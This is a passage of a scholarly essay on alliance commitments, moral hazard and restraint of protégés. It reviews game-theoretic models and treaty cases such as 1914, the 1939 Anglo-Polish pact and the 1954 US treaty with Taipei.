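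War can also happen when neither side can trust the other to keep to a deal. Suppose both know that the patron will help this year but not next year. If the protégé fights now, it secures the equivalent of 0.7 in each year, or 1.4 in total. If it waits, the adversary can push it down to 0.2 next year, so even if the adversary handed over the whole territory today, the protégé would get only 1.2 over the two years. A credible promise of generous terms next year could avoid the war, but nothing would hold the adversary to it once the patron had gone. A defence promise that everyone expects to expire can therefore make war more likely than a permanent one would.

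### Why a patron fights a war it doesn't want

The argument so far assumes that the patron will certainly help. But a patron can refuse, and it has good reason to consider refusing if its protégé started the quarrel. Benson, Bentley and Ray give two explanations for why it might fight anyway. It may care more about preserving the alliance than about avoiding the war, as in the accounts of Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary. Or it may fear that a deserted ally will join another camp. A patron may also fight to protect its reputation, which matters more if it has many allies, since all of them would see it desert one.

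Suppose a patron cares nothing for the disputed territory, would lose 0.2 by fighting a war over it, and would lose 0.3 by deserting the protégé, through lost bases and lost trust elsewhere. It will fight, even if it thinks the quarrel foolish. If it would lose 0.4 by fighting, it will stay out. Because the adversary and the protégé can both do this calculation, the penalty for desertion makes the promise credible to the adversary and also lets the protégé judge how far it can go. Once war comes, the patron may be willing to fight in some cases where it was unwilling when it signed the treaty. In the entrapment literature, this change emboldens the protégé.

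Reiter thinks that governments foresee this trap and avoid it. Against Fearon, he argues that war, especially nuclear war, is so destructive that leaders would rather keep a way out, even if their promises become less believable. They prefer sunk-cost signals for the same reason. In his view, Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam was an exception. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* finds that formal alliances with nuclear states help to deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the protégé's territory adds no further deterrence.

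Reiter's argument is strongest against the idea that treaties force countries into war, and weaker against the other explanations. A loophole gives a patron a legal excuse and makes staying out less embarrassing, but the patron may still fight because it needs the protégé's harbour, or because the protégé might otherwise offer it to another country.

### When emboldenment keeps the peace

The argument that emboldenment can strengthen deterrence comes from Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*.

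Alliances have been compared to insurance, and some treaties read rather like policies. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France was attacked, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. Unlike an accident, an aggressor chooses its victim, and it may leave alone a state that it expects to fight back.

Their model has one challenger and two states it might threaten. These two can agree in advance how much aid each will give the other in a war. When a crisis comes, the challenger either leaves its target alone or threatens it, and a threatened target either gives in or fights. Only the target knows how much a war would harm it.

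An invented example shows how the argument works. The challenger threatens to take half of what the target has, which is worth 1 in total. In a war the challenger would have a 30 per cent chance of winning everything, at a cost of 0.4. Fighting is therefore worth −0.1 to the challenger, so it would prefer to leave the target alone if it were sure of resistance. The target's war cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Giving in leaves the target with 0.5, while fighting leaves it with 0.7 on average, minus its war cost, so without an ally it fights only if that cost is below 0.2. An ally's aid adds to what the target gets from fighting.

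| Aid promised in a war | Chance that the target resists a threat | Challenger's expected gain from a threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.38 | A threat, with war one time in five |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.20 | A threat, with war half the time |
| 0.7 | 90% | −0.04 | No threat and no war |

In this example, a moderate promise is worse than either extreme because it makes the target more willing to fight without deterring the challenger. The larger promise makes the target even more willing to fight, which is why the challenger leaves the target alone. It also uses fewer resources, since the ally never has to deliver the aid. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay call this saving to the allies the "deterrence surplus". In their model, two states that can both deter the challenger with enough aid agree on a fully deterrent alliance without delay.

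The outcome changes if the challenger's losses from war are 0.2 instead of 0.4. Fighting is now worth 0.1 to it, so it will make the threat no matter how likely the target is to resist. Aid of 0.7 then raises the chance of war from one in five to nine in ten. Two targets in this position do best without an alliance, because it would only make them fight wars they would otherwise avoid.

In a mixed case, aid can protect one of the two states but not the other. The vulnerable state always promises its partner enough aid to deter the challenger, and never has to provide it because the challenger never attacks that partner. In return, the partner promises the vulnerable state some support, which it may have to provide.

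This is a good answer to a complaint that Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay attribute to Rauchhaus. Writers who blamed moral hazard for wars had often not explained why an adversary facing a bolder opponent wouldn't back down. In this model the adversary does back down, provided that war would leave it worse off.

But the model leaves out the kind of emboldenment that patrons fear most. The challenger always moves first, and the target can only resist or give in. It can't land soldiers on an empty island or demand a larger share. The finding that emboldening an ally can prevent war therefore covers only an ally's willingness to resist, not its willingness to provoke. The model also assumes that allies always deliver the aid they promised, so the reasons a patron might desert its ally don't affect the result.

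In Yuen's model, the protégé can bargain aggressively. *Ally provocateur* stresses that this may not make war more likely, while Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay write that the added aggression may raise the risk of war or affect the settlement. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how much each side can offer the other and on what each side knows.

### The interval before an alliance takes effect

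All of these models treat the alliance as ready when the crisis begins. Real alliances take time, because governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty and their armed forces have to learn to operate together. Benson and Smith (2025), in *The window before*, study this interval and argue that a completed alliance can deter an attack, while its preliminary stages may provoke one.

A state that expects its enemy to gain a powerful ally next year may do better by fighting this year. The enemy and its future ally could offer that state good terms to dissuade it from attacking, but they can't credibly promise to keep offering those terms once the alliance has made them stronger.

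An earlier working paper, *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (2021), contains the model. In each round, the patron and the protégé try to complete their alliance and succeed with a fixed probability. If they fail, the protégé offers the adversary a settlement, and the adversary either accepts it or attacks. An attack ends any chance of the alliance.

The peaceful outcome depends on concessions. In the worked example, war is worth 0.6 to the adversary before the alliance and 0.1 after it. Suppose a round lasts a year and the adversary values next year's gains at 80 per cent of this year's. If the allies have a 10 per cent chance of completing the alliance each year, the protégé must leave the adversary with 0.8 of the territory while it waits, rather than the 0.6 that would otherwise be enough. The protégé makes this concession for the chance to raise its own share from 0.2 to 0.9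 when the alliance takes effect.

These concessions have a limit, because the protégé can't give away more than everything. It can buy peace only if the yearly chance of completing the alliance is no higher than

(1 − δ)(1 − w) / (δ × d),

where δ is the weight the adversary puts on next year compared with this year, w is the value of war to it today, and d is how much the alliance would reduce that value. With δ = 0.8, w = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If the yearly chance is 25 per cent, even the whole territory isn't enough to buy off the adversary. It attacks unless the allies succeed at the first attempt, so the probability of war is 75 per cent. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, the probability of war falls to 10 per cent, because the adversary will probably be too late. The risk of war is therefore zero for slow alliances, jumps once completion becomes likely enough, and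 falls again as the process gets faster still.

The allies can also avoid war by weakening the alliance. At a yearly chance of 25 per cent, reducing the patron's help from 0.5 to 0.4 would make a peaceful deal possible again. Benson and Smith find that allies are often better off accepting such limits. This gives allies a second reason, besides restraining the protégé, to make narrow or slow commitments. Benson and Smith's example is the 1990 negotiations over German unification. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO after receiving large loans, and the talks also produced limits on NATO troops and a timetable for Soviet withdrawal.

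Benson and Smith examined the wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that any began as an attempt to stop an alliance from forming. The United States did not attack to prevent the Sino-Soviet treaty of 1950, and Russia did not attack to stop Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic from joining NATO in 1999. This fits the model but is a weak test of it, because the model predicts peace when alliances form slowly, when they add only a little strength, and usually when they form very fast. An outsider can rarely measure in advance how likely two governments are to complete an alliance within a year, so it is hard to name a peaceful case that would count against the model.

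The summary of the published article (2022) puts more weight on provocation, and reports finding the mechanism in some instances of NATO expansion and in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954. The evidence in the Taiwan case is unusually direct. In July 1954, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee wrote that its central task in the struggle against the United States was to break up the planned defence treaty between Washington and Chiang Kai-shek. Many scholars read the shelling of Quemoy that September as an attempt to block the treaty, which went ahead anyway.

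## Conditional and ambiguous promises in theory

In the worked example, a promise of certain help, however the war began, stopped the adversary from demanding more territory but led the protégé to demand more. Suppose the patron instead promises help only if the adversary attacks. A protégé that started a war would then fight alone and could expect 0.2 from it, less than the 0.5 it already holds. An adversary that started one would also face the patron and could expect only 0.1. Neither would gain by attacking, so in theory this conditional commitment both deters the adversary and restrains the protégé.

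A patron that promises help only if its protégé is attacked has to work out who attacked first, which the two sides will usually dispute. It also has to want to keep to the condition once the war has begun. Trager finds no equilibrium in which a patron can convince the others that it will help only a protégé that does not challenge the status quo. He reasons that a patron decides whether to fight based on what it would gain or lose from the outcome. Losing a harbour to the enemy, for example, does the patron the same harm whoever fired first. A patron that would fight to prevent that loss will therefore fight for a reckless protégé too, and the protégé knows this.

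Trager's result covers a single crisis, considered alone, in which war ends in outright victory or defeat. He allows one exception, for a patron that cares whether its protégé listens to it because other states will notice. In the earlier example, the patron would lose 0.2 by fighting and 0.3 by deserting its protégé. Suppose that 0.1 of the loss from desertion is the harbour and 0.2 is the trust of other allies. If those allies would forgive the patron for deserting a protégé that started the war, it would lose only 0.1 by doing so and will stay out. If the harbour accounts for 0.25 of the loss, the patron will fight whoever started the war. A conditional promise is therefore more believable from a patron that worries mainly about its reputation than from one that needs the protégé itself.

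### How much doubt keeps the peace

An ambiguous commitment doesn't require the patron to judge who attacked. Suppose everyone expects the patron to help with probability *q*. The protégé's chance of winning a war is then *p* + *q* × *r*, its chance alone plus the expected value of the help. Neither side gains by challenging its present share as long as *q* lies between

(*s* − 0.1 − *p*) / *r* and (*s* + 0.1 − *p*) / *r*.

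Below the lower limit, the adversary does better by fighting, and above the upper limit, the protégé does better by fighting. With the numbers used so far (*s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5), the limits are 0.2 and 0.6.

| Probability of help | Protégé's chance of winning | Value of war to the protégé | Value of war to the adversary | Side that wants to change the even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
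| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Adversary |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Protégé |

Only the product of *q* and *r* matters here. A 40 per cent chance of help worth 0.5 has the same effect as certain help worth 0.2. A patron might therefore prefer to promise a small force and be sure of sending it. Benson explains that others may not believe such a promise from a powerful patron, because once it has entered a war it will want to win and will send whatever that takes.

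With a stronger patron, whose help adds 0.65 instead of 0.5, the limits fall to about 0.15 and 0.46. A promise that makes help 50 per cent likely therefore keeps the peace with the original patron but emboldens the protégé of the stronger one. A patron that builds up its forces would have to become less reliable to keep its protégé in check. A weaker protégé raises the limits. If its chance of winning alone were 0.1 and help again added 0.5, the limits would be 0.6 and 1, and the patron could promise certain help without emboldening it.

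All of this assumes both sides share the same estimate of *q*. If they disagree, there may again be no settlement that satisfies both. In the original example, war becomes unavoidable once the protégé's estimate exceeds the adversary's by more than 0.4, which is also the distance between the two limits. With the stronger patron, a gap of about 0.31 is enough. A vague promise leaves more room for such disagreement than a clear one.

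### Telling each side something different

If the mistaken estimates are reversed, and the protégé puts the probability of help at 0.1 while the adversary puts it at 0.7, each values war at only 0.25 and peace is very secure. Snyder's idea of warning both sides is meant to produce this result. As Benson reads it, the patron should convince the adversary that it will fight and the protégé that it probably won't. This takes at least two messages, preferably private ones, and Benson doubts that a patron could keep it up. Both sides understand the patron's predicament, so each has reason to discount what it hears.

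In an extension of his model, Trager shows that even an adversary that ignores the patron's private message can infer the patron's intentions from the protégé's behavior, because a protégé that has been told privately that it will fight alone will act accordingly.

In 1939 Germany wanted Danzig and the "Corridor", the Polish land that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. Britain committed itself to defend Poland's independence, but not necessarily all its territory. A British assessment had warned that a pact might make Poland unwilling to compromise and start a European war, perhaps over Danzig alone, before British forces were ready. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, urged the Poles to keep negotiating and to consult London before doing anything irrevocable. In mid-August Hitler argued that Britain would not fight for Poland, because a Poland with real British backing would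 have been more "cocky". He also took Britain's refusal to lend Poland money as a sign that Britain was not serious. Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September.

Hitler may have been collecting reasons for a decision he had already made, since Germany never intended the talks to end without annexation. But his inference was reasonable, because a protégé that its patron has successfully restrained looks much like one without a patron.

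### Why a loophole can look like a refusal

Schelling objected to loopholes in commitments because the adversary can see them too. Fearon's signalling model explains why a commitment with visible loopholes should fail to deter. Since a patron that means to fight can prove it with a costly enough commitment, an adversary that sees a half-hearted one concludes that the patron doesn't mean to fight. Patrons that do mean to fight foresee this and never send half-hearted signals, so the adversary's conclusion is correct. Yet real governments do send such signals, and Zagare and Kilgour quote Fearon wondering "why we sometimes observe halfhearted signals when convincing ones are possible".

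Adding the protégé, as Benson recommends, changes the result. Suppose everyone thinks that 40 per cent of patrons in a given position would fight, and that all such patrons stay vague. The probability of help is then 0.4, and in the worked example neither side challenges the even split. A willing patron that wants the border left alone would gain nothing by proving its willingness, because its protégé would then demand more. If an unwilling patron admitted that it wouldn't fight, the adversary would demand more. Both do better by staying vague, so vagueness doesn't reveal whether a patron would fight.

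However, the patron cannot choose the 40 per cent. If outsiders think that 80 per cent of such patrons would fight, the protégé will be emboldened even if the patron stays vague. In Trager's version, a fairly strong protégé goes ahead without any promise because it expects the patron to come to its aid once the fighting starts. The patron would rather restrain it but cannot do so at the last moment.

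Vagueness may also reflect weak commitment rather than strategy. In the last months of the Chinese Civil War in the late 1940s, the Truman administration gave the Nationalists weak financial support. Benson, following Thomas Christensen, attributes this to a wish to abandon a side that was about to lose while placating the Nationalists' American supporters. He warns against seeing it as a shrewd attempt to deter one side and restrain the other.

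### A patron that might go either way

Zagare and Kilgour model the adversary, the protégé and the patron in one game. The adversary first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the protégé gives in or holds firm. If the protégé holds firm, the patron either supports it or deserts it. If the patron supports it, the adversary backs down or fights. A deserted protégé has to give in, but it can also punish the patron by changing sides. Only the adversary knows for certain whether it would fight, and only the protégé knows for certain whether it would change sides.

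In their numerical example, the patron gets 1 if it fights, 2 if it deserts the protégé and the protégé stays loyal, and 0 if it deserts and the protégé leaves. Against an adversary that is sure to fight, the patron therefore does better by fighting than by deserting if the protégé is more than 50 per cent likely to leave when deserted. If everyone believes the protégé is that likely to leave, the patron always gives support, the protégé always holds firm, and the adversary never makes a demand.

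If the protégé is less likely to leave, the patron can do no better than support it some of the time, which Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy. When the chance of its leaving is just under 50 per cent, the patron gives support exactly half the time. A loyal protégé gets 2 by conceding at once, 4 from a war fought with help, and 0 if it holds firm and the patron deserts it. With even odds of support, holding firm is also worth 2 on average, so a loyal protégé sometimes concedes and sometimes bluffs.

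The straddle strategy sometimes deters an adversary that would rather back down than fight, but never one that would rather fight. Zagare and Kilgour think this explains Sir Edward Grey's record. Germany confronted France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and backed down both times, but by August 1914 its leaders preferred a European war to another retreat. They also reject the standard criticism that Grey should have spoken plainly. Until German troops entered Belgium, much of the British cabinet and most of the public wanted to stay neutral, so a firm threat would not have been credible. On their account, his policy was sensible but bound to fail against a determined Germany.

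The model fits 1914 less closely than this suggests. In the model, the patron worries that its protégé will change sides, but Zagare and Kilgour accept that France seems not to have had that option in July 1914. They replace this worry with Britain's uncertainty about what would happen if it abandoned France. That keeps the patron's calculation but removes the protégé's threat to change sides, which produces most of the model's results. Benson objects that this threat is missing from other important cases too, since the United States did not fear that Chiang Kai-shek would find another protector.

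The odds are also strange as a policy, because a patron that supports its protégé half the time in this model would do just as well by always or never supporting it. Those odds are the ones that leave the protégé undecided about whether to give way. The protégé can only respond to demands, so "restraint" here means sometimes giving way to the adversary, which is different from refraining from a provocation such as landing soldiers on another state's island.

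### When the protégé has other friends

Timothy Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003) is about a state that wants to stop two others from fighting each other. He calls this state the pivot. *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), a review of the book, lists the conditions that make the strategy possible. The two adversaries must fear each other more than they fear the pivot. The pivot must be at least as powerful as they are, prefer the status quo, and believe that both are revisionist states that would go to war if they were sure of its support.

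*Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence* (Knopf, 2006) describes two threats that a pivot can make. It can tell a state that needs its help that it will stay neutral, and it can tell a state that is counting on its neutrality that it will join the other side. In the worked example, the pivot would threaten the protégé with neutrality and the adversary with intervention. Each threat can undermine the other, and Crawford argues that preventing this requires ambiguity, so that neither state knows what the pivot would do if that state started a war.

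Crawford finds that the strategy worked for Bismarck, who kept Austria and Russia from war in the 1870s, and for the United States, which did the same with Greece and Turkey during the Cyprus crises of the 1960s. It failed for Britain in 1914, although he thinks Grey's ambiguity restrained France and Germany somewhat in the last days of the crisis. He argues that Britain failed because a pivot loses its influence when the states it is trying to hold back have other useful allies, as France had in Russia and Germany had in Austria-Hungary.

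Zagare and Kilgour reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, deterrence is most secure when the protégé can credibly threaten to realign. They argue that Crawford would need to show that straddle strategies succeeded in similar crises because the parties lacked other allies. They also doubt that losing Austrian support would have kept Germany from war with France, because Austria-Hungary added little to German strength except, at first, in the east. That exception matters more than they allow, because the Schlieffen Plan depended on Austrian help there.

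Separating deterrence from restraint resolves much of the disagreement. A patron has more to lose by deserting a protégé that can change sides. That makes the patron's support more certain, which deters the adversary. It also frees the protégé from any fear of desertion. In Zagare and Kilgour's most peaceful equilibrium, the protégé would always hold firm, and the patron keeps the peace by deterrence alone. Crawford's pivot, by contrast, needs to restrain both sides, which is harder when they have other allies to turn to.

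Crawford's own cases show a further danger, which Knopf calls a "blame game". If each side thinks the pivot will turn against whoever starts the war, each has a reason to manoeuvre the other into escalating. Knopf also complains that the theory offers little help in a crisis, because a government can't do much about other states' alliances once one has begun.

### A public promise that help may come

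Benson's own proposal is simpler than these. The patron makes one public commitment in advance, under which it might or might not intervene. It doesn't have to deceive anyone or pretend to be weak, and the protégé doesn't need another protector. This uncertainty shifts some of the risk back to the protégé, much as an insurance excess leaves the policyholder with part of the loss.

*A Theory of Commitment Design* (Benson 2012) adds a patron to the standard bargaining model of war. The patron chooses a type of commitment before bargaining starts and, if bargaining fails, decides how much help to send. Ambiguity makes both sides moderate their demands, which can produce settlements that suit the patron better. In the paper's example, when the probability of help is 0.4, the acceptable settlements range from 0.4 to 0.6, on either side of the existing border, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 when help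 is guaranteed.

Four factors determine which commitment is best:

| Factor | Effect on the patron's choice |
|---|---|
| The patron's power | The more its help is worth, the more a firm promise emboldens the protégé, so strong patrons have more reason to add conditions or doubt. |
| The value it places on the protégé's security | A patron that values this highly has less to fear from moral hazard and can promise more firmly. |
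| Shared aims in the dispute | A patron that would be glad to see the protégé gain territory has little reason to restrain it. |
| How well it can observe hostile acts | A condition about who attacked is useful only if the patron can tell whether the event has occurred. |

Power, concern for the ally and shared aims determine how much the patron needs to restrain its protégé, and what the patron can observe affects how it can do so. Benson first models a crisis in which only the adversary can start the bargaining, then one in which the protégé can too. A condition about who acted first becomes useful in the second case. In *Errata*, a list of corrections to his book, Benson (2013) predicts that ambiguous and unconditional promises will be more common than conditional ones if the patron can't observe such acts. This makes sense because a patron that can't enforce a condition must either accept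 the risk of emboldenment or make its help less likely.

The theory works least well when a patron cares a great deal about the protégé's survival but dislikes its aims. Such a patron badly needs a way to restrain it, but everyone can see in advance that the patron will want to save the protégé if war comes.

### Can anyone promise a probability?

Trager objects that Benson assumes, without showing, that patrons can make conditional and probabilistic promises. When the war starts, the patron either fights or doesn't. If deserting its ally would be worse for it than fighting, a promise to help with probability 0.4 amounts to a promise to help.

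Benson suggests tying the decision to intervene to something that neither the patron nor the protégé controls. A patron that wanted a 25 per cent chance of intervening could, he writes, promise to do so if two randomly chosen world leaders were taller than a third. (The chance of that is one in three, not 25 per cent, since each of the three leaders is equally likely to be the shortest.) He points out that, in practice, many alliances leave the decision to an outside body, whose answer nobody knows when the treaty is signed.

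A random draw has no effect if the patron can ignore the result. If the result is to stay out, the patron will obey only if it now loses less by staying out than by fighting, which could happen if its other allies accepted the draw as a good excuse. In the earlier example, where the harbour was worth 0.1 and the trust of other allies 0.2, a patron with that excuse would stay out. If the result is to fight, deserting its ally must hurt the patron enough to make it fight. A probabilistic promise therefore depends, like a conditional one, on other allies caring whether the patron kept to its terms.

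Chance can also enter a crisis without anyone promising it. Schelling (1980) devoted one chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to randomized promises and threats, and another to threats that leave "something to chance". *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models the second idea as a crisis between two states over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. The conventional forces they deploy affect both who would win a conventional fight and how likely it is to turn nuclear. A patron could therefore create a real risk for the adversary by deploying conventional forces, without drawing lots. But the model has no protégé, so it leaves open whether that risk would restrain one or encourage it to use the danger as leverage.

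Delegating the decision to a legislature or an alliance council comes closer to what governments do. The members are harder to predict than a single leader, and a government can't simply overrule them. But their votes aren't random, because they consider the same harbour and the same worried allies as the government. If those stakes plainly favour war, both the adversary and the protégé can guess the result.

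## What alliance treaties actually promise

Governments have written conditional or uncertain promises into treaties for two centuries, though theorists disagree about whether a patron can make such promises credible. Negotiators argue over these clauses word by word, so an exception usually reflects something at least one of them feared. Limiting a promise to unprovoked attacks suggests worry about a reckless ally, while demanding automatic help suggests worry about desertion. These inferences aren't always safe, because governments also copy wording from older treaties.

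### Sorting the promises

Earlier research reported that allies joined their partners in war only about 25 per cent of the time. Leeds, Mitchell and Long question that figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* because many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region. An ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover has not violated the treaty. Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002) introduced the dataset now known as ATOP in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944* to record what states had promised. It separates promises to defend a partner from promises to join its attacks, stay neutral, refrain from attacking it, or consult it in a crisis. Later versions of the dataset extend past 2000.

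Benson, in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), finds these categories too broad and sorts treaties by aim and trigger instead. Following Schelling, he separates treaties meant to deter an adversary from acting from those meant to compel it to act. In 1832 Britain and France agreed to embargo Dutch ships and send in French troops unless the Dutch left Belgian territory. In the 1939 Pact of Steel, Germany and Italy promised each other all their forces in any war, whoever began it. ATOP classes both agreements as offensive, although the Dutch could avoid an attack by leaving and the Pact of Steel gave its targets no such choice. It also classes an 1856 agreement by Austria, France and Britain to uphold the Crimean War settlement as offensive, although the agreement was meant to stop Russia from undoing that settlement.

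An alliance's trigger is the event that obliges its members to help. In his 2012 book, Benson counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to a member. Of these, 74 were unconditional, 139 applied only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 were ambiguous, meaning that members had no automatic duty to fight. The 139 conditional alliances, more than half the total, rest on the kind of promise that Trager thinks a patron cannot make credible in a single crisis. Governments may know something the model leaves out, such as how much a written condition helps them justify staying out of a war. Or they may prefer treaties that don't appear to endorse aggression.

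The ambiguous group is the hardest to classify. Benson's 2011 article, which covers the same years, counts 64 unconditional promises, 139 conditional ones and 64 ambiguous ones. The counts aren't quite comparable, because the article counts each promise separately when a treaty contains several. Even promises classed as unconditional may have limits. The Soviet Union's 1948 treaty with Romania applied if Germany tried to "renew its policy of aggression", so it could take effect before either ally was attacked, but Benson reads such treaties as excusing members from helping an ally that uses force to expand.

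### Who decides whether the promise applies

In the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised to help one another against an unprovoked attack. Benson points out that each could decide for itself that an ally had provoked an attack, and stay out without breaking the treaty. Italy declared itself neutral in August 1914 on the ground that Austria-Hungary had started the war, and it joined the other side the following year.

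On 25 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland, Britain and Poland each promised the other "all the support and assistance in its power" against aggression by a European power. The promise also covered any action that threatened a party's independence, even indirectly, if that party considered it vital to resist by force. This gave Poland a large say over when Britain had to fight, after Britain had spent months urging it to be careful. By then, deterring Germany evidently mattered more to Britain than restraining Poland.

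A secret protocol made the treaty narrower in one respect, by defining the European power as Germany. When the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on 17 September, Britain did not declare war on it. Britain already had strong reasons to avoid a second enemy, and under the protocol it could do so without breaking its promise to fight.

American treaties leave more of the decision with the patron. In the 1954 treaty with the Nationalists in Taipei, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955), each party recognises that an attack on the other's territories would endanger "its own peace and safety" and declares that it would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Benson finds this second phrase in many American alliances and reads it as a promise that help may come, since Congress could refuse. This reading may overstate the doubt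 the phrase creates, because Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress. An adversary that remembered this would not have expected a vote in Congress to stop the next president.

### Quemoy and the treaty with Taipei

The Nationalists proposed the treaty in December 1953, and some American officials saw little need for it. MacArthur, a State Department official and nephew of the general, noted in *Memorandum by the Counselor (MacArthur) to Harold N. Waddell* in March 1954 that public statements had already made clear that the United States would fight for Taiwan. The department's European bureau was more worried about what a treaty might imply. It withdrew its objection in August on the assumption that the text would not suggest an alliance to expand Nationalist territory by force, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian (1954).

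The Communists began shelling Quemoy in early September, and Dulles flew to Taipei on the 9th. American officials wanted to keep the offshore islands out of the guarantee without letting the Communists take them. A record of talks that November, also from the Office of the Historian, describes a plan to take the matter to the United Nations. If Beijing accepted, the Nationalists would keep the islands, while the treaty protected Taiwan and the Pescadores.

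Limiting the territory the treaty covered would not stop Chiang from starting a war, so Washington also asked for a veto. On 10 December, eight days after signing the treaty, Dulles and the Nationalist foreign minister, George Yeh, exchanged notes about its operation. Any use of force from Taiwan or other territory the Nationalists held would be "a matter of joint agreement", except in a clear emergency of self-defence. The Nationalists also needed Washington's agreement to move jointly supplied forces off Taiwan if doing so would seriously weaken the island's defences. Dulles had summarised these terms for Eisenhower and called the negotiation difficult in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, published by the Office of the Historian.

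Unlike a condition or an ambiguous promise, this veto controls what the protégé does rather than what the patron will do afterwards. In the island story, a similar agreement would have let the naval power forbid the landing of the fifty soldiers. A veto works only if the protégé obeys, but Chiang could hardly have invaded the mainland without American supplies.

Benson describes the notes as secret and says they left the United States free to decide whether to help. He treats them as half of a double message, the other half being Dulles and Eisenhower's loose public talk about using nuclear weapons against China. The text of the notes supports only part of this account. They required the two governments to agree before either used force from Nationalist territory, but did not change the promise to defend Taiwan. The notes were secret only briefly. In November Dulles sent the draft to his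 ambassador in a top secret telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*. On 6 January 1955 Eisenhower gave the final notes to the Senate, which had them printed.

Publishing them probably did little harm, even on Schelling's view of visible loopholes. Beijing would have learned from them only that Chiang needed permission to attack it, which was reassuring if anything. Dulles was willing to be clear about Taiwan itself, but was deliberately vague about the offshore islands. In his report to Eisenhower, included in the U.S. Senate document, he hoped the treaty would "prevent hostile miscalculations".

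That uncertainty caused problems. In January 1955 Communist troops captured Yijiangshan, one of the smaller islands, and the Nationalists soon evacuated the nearby Dachens with American help. On 24 January Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to use force to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and what Taiwan Today calls "other related areas", which again left unclear whether Quemoy was covered. The vagueness also alarmed Britain. Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* quotes Winston Churchill's warning to Eisenhower that a war to keep the islands for Chiang "would not be defensible here".

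Beijing shelled Quemoy again in August 1958. That October, after talks with Dulles, the Nationalists publicly renounced force as their means of returning to the mainland. The Harvard Crimson (1958) reported Dulles's statement that the United States would neither attack the Chinese Communists nor "tolerate attacks" on them in the Taiwan Strait. The policy arguably worked, since Beijing never took Quemoy and Chiang never invaded the mainland. However, it did not prevent two bombardments, and Chiang was too weak to invade alone anyway.

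### Taiwan without a treaty

Either party could end the 1954 treaty on a year's notice. The United States gave notice when it recognised the government in Beijing, and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan and treats any attempt to settle its future by force as a matter of grave concern. It does not oblige the United States to fight, so the ambiguity Dulles had kept about defending a few small islands now applied to Taiwan itself.

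In 2012, Benson wrote that Washington, Taipei and Beijing all acknowledged an American commitment to Taiwan, but none could be sure that it required the United States to intervene. Joe Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, and his officials then insisted that policy had not changed. In February 2025, Donald Trump declined to say whether he would allow China to take Taiwan by force. Benson acknowledges that the long peace in the strait might have nothing to do with the American commitment. A single case can't settle the question, and this one is unusual because a hundred miles of water separate the two sides.

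### Why democracies promise less

Other democracies also write careful treaties. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) think this is because democratic leaders risk more by breaking a promise. Voters can remove a leader who has damaged the country's reputation, and can do so more easily than a dictator's subjects can. They may also punish a leader who takes them into an unpopular war. A leader whose ally is attacked could therefore lose office for breaking the promise or for keeping it, so the safest course is to promise less.

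Chiba and colleagues tested this on 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, leaving out pure non-aggression pacts. In 171 of them, the members promised only to consult each other in a crisis. Britain and France made such an agreement in 1912. Their military staffs planned together, but neither government had to fight. With other factors held at their averages, the chance that an alliance promises only consultation is 20 per cent if none of its founders is a democracy, 35 per cent if half are, and 55 per cent if all are. The pattern remains when they drop alliances involving the United States or those formed during the Cold War, so American treaty drafting does not alone explain it.

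In a sample of 260 defence pacts, 116 limited the duty to fight to a particular enemy, a particular place or an unprovoked attack. In the Southeast Asian treaty of 1954, for example, the United States promised to fight only against "communist aggression", so that it would not have to help Pakistan against India. Limits are more common in pacts where a larger share of the founders were democracies. The evidence for this pattern is less firm, because few defence pacts have only democratic members, and the estimates don't show a clear difference between those and pacts in which half the members are democracies. Pacts that require consultation in a crisis have fewer limits, perhaps because allies expect to influence each other before anyone fights.

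All of this evidence comes from finished treaties, which don't show which government asked for which terms. When a democracy and a dictatorship sign a limited pact, the dictatorship may have wanted the limit.

### What the weaker side asks for

Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* recounts that in negotiations with the United States in the early 1950s, the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, wanted automatic help, a permanent American garrison and support for reunifying Korea by force. He had alarmed Washington by releasing thousands of North Korean prisoners in protest at the armistice of 1953. The Americans wanted a looser promise and more control over South Korean forces. The U.S. Senate (1954) ratified the treaty only "with an understanding", which limited American help to cases of outside attack on territory that the United States recognised as lawfully under South Korean administration.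 The treaty would not automatically have covered land that Rhee seized in the north.

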